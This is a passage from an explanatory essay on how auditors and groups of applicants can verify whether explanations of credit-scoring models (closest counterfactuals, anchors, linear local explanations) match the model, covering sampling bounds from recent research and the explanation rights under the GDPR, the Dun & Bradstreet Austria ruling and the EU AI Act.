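An auditor can check whether a supplied counterfactual is valid with one query. The company may also claim that it is the closest counterfactual, which is much harder to verify. Yadav and colleagues note that checking closeness can be computationally hard for some types of model.

One proposed check uses sampling. The auditor draws random points from a ball centered on the original input, with the supplied counterfactual on its edge. Any point classified differently from the original input refutes the claim that the supplied counterfactual is the closest one. That point becomes the new estimate of the closest counterfactual, and the auditor repeats the search in the smaller ball it defines.

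For example, the lender might tell the applicant with 0.5 in income and 0.5 in savings that her closest counterfactual is to raise her savings to just over 1. That change is valid, but it moves her 0.5, and the boundary is only 0.3 away. About 14% of the circle of radius 0.5 around her lies across the boundary, so twenty random queries inside the circle have a 95% chance of exposing the false claim. Finding the true distance takes more queries. Once the best counterfactual found is 0.31 away, only about 0.35% of the remaining circle lies across the boundary, and the auditor needs about 865 queries for a 95% chance of finding a closer one.

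More features also make the search harder. With twenty features and a flat boundary at six tenths of the ball's radius, as in the lender's false claim, only 0.12% of the ball is across the boundary. Exposing the claim would take about 2,400 queries instead of twenty. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work well in some cases. The method can prove that a counterfactual isn't the closest, but not that it is.

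The auditor also has to know which distance measure the company used and which changes it allowed. If the lender used the scaled distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend and savings varied twice as much as income, or if its search held income fixed, its explanation could be honest and still differ from the one the auditor finds with other settings.

The one-query audit of a linear model relies on the supplied counterfactual being the closest one, so a valid label alone is not enough to trust a "no", meaning that the model does not use savings. The auditor can still trust a "yes" if resetting savings to its original value in the counterfactual changes the prediction back, since this proves that the model uses savings, whoever suggested the inputs.

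### When testing without explanations is better

Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who thinks the company is likely to lie should test random pairs of inputs instead of collecting and verifying anchors. They reason that verifying an anchor's precision to within Δ takes a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², while random testing takes a number proportional to 1/Δ if a share Δ of all pairs reveals the feature under audit.

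| Δ | Queries to verify one anchor | Queries for the whole audit with random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 740 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 18,400 | 600 |

The comparison treats the error in an anchor's precision as equal to how often a feature changes the prediction, but the two need not be related. It also overstates how many queries verification needs. The theorem about auditing with anchors assumes that they have perfect precision, and a single exception refutes that claim. If 300 samples contain no exceptions, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the inputs satisfying the rule are exceptions. The conclusion still stands, because checking one anchor this way takes half as many queries as the whole audit with random pairs, and the audit with anchors needs many anchors.

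Yadav and colleagues say that an auditor who catches the company lying can stop and report the lie, continue with explanations she estimates herself, or fall back on random pairs. They prefer random pairs to estimated explanations because estimating takes so much computation.

### Checking explanations from a pool of cases

So far the auditor has been able to choose her inputs. Rejected applicants who pool their letters, or a charity that collects the letters for them, can't do this. They have only the cases that occurred, each with a decision and an explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how many such cases it takes to tell whether the explanations match the model.

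They describe a local explanation of an input x as a region R around x and a simple classifier g that is supposed to imitate the model f inside it. For an anchor, R is a box and g gives every point in the box the same class. They treat LIME and gradient-based explanations as a linear classifier in a ball. SHAP doesn't fit the definition because it has no clear region. They don't discuss counterfactuals, but the claim that a counterfactual is the closest one to x fits, since it implies that all points closer to x, which form a ball, have the same class as x.

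The local loss of an explanation is the share of real cases in its region that it gets wrong,

P( g(z) ≠ f(z) | z is in R ).

An anchor's local loss is one minus its precision on the real data. The auditor sets a threshold γ and tries to estimate the share of inputs whose explanations have a local loss of γ or more. If γ is 0.1, the lender's rule "income at most 0.75" is unacceptable because its local loss is 0.23, while "income at most 0.75 and savings at most 0.75" is acceptable because its loss is 0.005. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg count unacceptable explanations instead of averaging the losses because an average couldn't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

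The number of cases needed depends mainly on locality, the smallest share of the data distribution that falls inside the region of any one explanation. For anchors, locality is the smallest coverage on the real data. When locality is small, an explanation may apply to few cases, so a collection of letters will contain few that could contradict it.

### The lower and upper bounds

The lower bound applies to every possible auditing method. For any method and almost any data distribution, there is a classifier with a set of anchor-like explanations of locality λ on which the method fails at least a third of the time if it has fewer than about

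c₀ / ( ε λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

cases. Here ε is the larger of the auditor's two tolerances (one for the threshold γ and one for the estimated share), and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, this is roughly proportional to 1/λ.

An auditor might combine weak evidence from many regions, so showing that each region contains few cases isn't enough for the proof. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore construct random classifiers for which fewer than about 1/ε cases from a region give no information about which classifier produced them. About half the explanations are unacceptable in one group of classifiers, and the share in the other group is higher by four times the auditor's tolerance, so no single estimate can be accurate for both. With probability at least 5/6, the auditor sees data that leave each group with a probability of at least 2/5. She is therefore wrong with probability at least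 5/6 × 2/5 = 1/3.

The upper bound comes from a method that does work. The auditor divides the cases into two parts and uses the second to test the explanations in the first, by counting how often each explanation is wrong about the second-part cases in its region. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, she needs

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ is the tolerance for the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance for the estimated share. This is again proportional to 1/λ when locality is small, so locality largely determines the cost.

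Suppose an auditor uses Hoeffding's inequality to set a sample size of 740 cases inside one anchor's region. If she has to wait for those cases to occur, the total number of cases she needs is 740 divided by the anchor's coverage. In Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 simulations, the average anchor for one loan model covered 28.6% of cases, so she would need about 2,600 borrowers. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, the average anchor covered 1.1%, so she would need about 67,000 people. If she can generate suitable inputs and query the model on them, she needs 740 queries in both cases.

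Neither bound shows what happens with ordinary tabular data. The lower bound requires both tolerances to be below 1/48, and its proof assumes that locality is below ε₂², so it applies only when the narrowest explanation covers less than about 0.04% of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the locality assumption extremely mild because they expect locality to shrink exponentially with the number of features. Many anchors on tabular data cover far more than 0.04%, though the narrowest in a large set may not.

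Using the smallest region can also exaggerate the difficulty. For the invented lender with ten features, the anchors for the rare approvals cover about 0.1% of applications, while the empty anchor is enough for every refusal. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.01 could leave out the approved applicants, because they can't change the estimated share by more than 0.001.

A low loss is also only a minimum requirement. An explanation whose region contains only the input is never wrong, but it gives the applicant only the prediction they already have. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that explanations can match the model in their regions and still mislead people in other ways.

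### Three concentric spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example to show how small locality can become. Its data lie on three concentric spheres. The middle sphere has a radius of 1, and the others are slightly smaller and slightly larger, by amounts that depend on the number of dimensions d. Each case is equally likely to come from any of the three spheres. The classifier assigns the inner and outer spheres to one class and the middle sphere to the other.

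Take any point on the outer sphere and explain its class with a linear classifier in a ball around it. A large ball contains parts of several spheres, and a flat boundary can't separate the curved layers. A ball small enough to avoid this problem contains very little of the data. They prove that either the explanation is wrong for at least one sixth of the cases in its ball, or the ball contains at most

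3^(1−d)

of the data. In five dimensions that is one case in 81, and in ten it is one in 19,683. In twenty dimensions it is 3⁻¹⁹, about one in 1.16 billion. A pool of a million decisions would almost certainly contain no other case with which to test the explanation.

The theorem concerns linear explanations in balls and doesn't apply to anchors, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write that similar examples are possible for anchors. They think anchors can be useful and auditable on tabular data with few features. For images, they expect anchors to have the same problem as linear explanations, because an image anchor's region consists mostly of unrealistic composites and real photographs hardly ever fall inside it.

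They proved the bounds but didn't measure the locality of any explainer on real data. Their claim that locality is often prohibitively small in practice rests on this example and on the observation that explanations of images are highly specific to the image. We don't yet know how often a real audit would run into the bounds.

They conclude that a group of users can never guarantee that a complex model's explanations are trustworthy, and that the only option is a third-party auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data. They leave open which kinds of access would be enough.

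### What European law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar problem on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. A Vienna court hearing her case asked whether she was entitled to enough information to check the explanation, since a right to an explanation would otherwise be useless against a company that gave false information.

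In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that the GDPR created no such binding right. The company must explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.

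The judgment comes close to recommending counterfactuals but doesn't require them. It states that the Vienna court could find it transparent enough to tell the woman to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also says only that this "could" be appropriate. A single sparse counterfactual might still not be enough, because the judgment also requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. If the invented lender told the refused applicant only that 0.375 more income would have got her the loan, she wouldn't learn that it had also considered her savings.

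The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the result it gave her and the result of the actual profiling, but it didn't give her the means to verify the explanation herself. An expert had proposed a list of disclosures to the Vienna court for this purpose, including the mathematical formula and other scores calculated with the same rule over a full year, but the Court didn't adopt it.

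If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The GDPR also entitles data protection authorities to all the information they need for their tasks, which could presumably include access to a model. The judgment gives no such access to an independent auditor or a group of applicants.

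The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lets a person ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for lenders it would matter most where the GDPR right doesn't apply, such as when an employee makes the decision based on a score. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk.

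Article 86 doesn't mention counterfactuals or anchors, and it gives neither the person nor an auditor access to the model. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the market, but documentation doesn't let them query the model.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to postpone many of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, so it doesn't cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general application date as unchanged.

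The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption lets a private lender keep its existing scoring model without ever owing an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR right would still apply to its fully automated decisions. The GDPR right could change too, because in August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a draft regulation that would amend the GDPR (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).
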